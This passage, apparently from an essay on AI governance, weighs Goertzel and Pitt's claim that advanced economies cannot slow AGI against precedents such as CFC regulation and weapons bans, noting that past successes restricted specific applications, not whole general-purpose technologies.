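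Goertzel and Pitt's claim holds as worded, because no advanced economy has slowed a technology that meets all of their conditions. But CFCs came close to being a counterexample, which suggests that high profits and speculative risks don't make control impossible. Sotala and Yampolskiy were right that international regulation has often worked. They also admitted that nobody had permanently given up a general-purpose technology like AGI. None of the successes here required that, because countries gave up only particular weapons, gases and experiments and kept the physics, chemistry and biology behind them.
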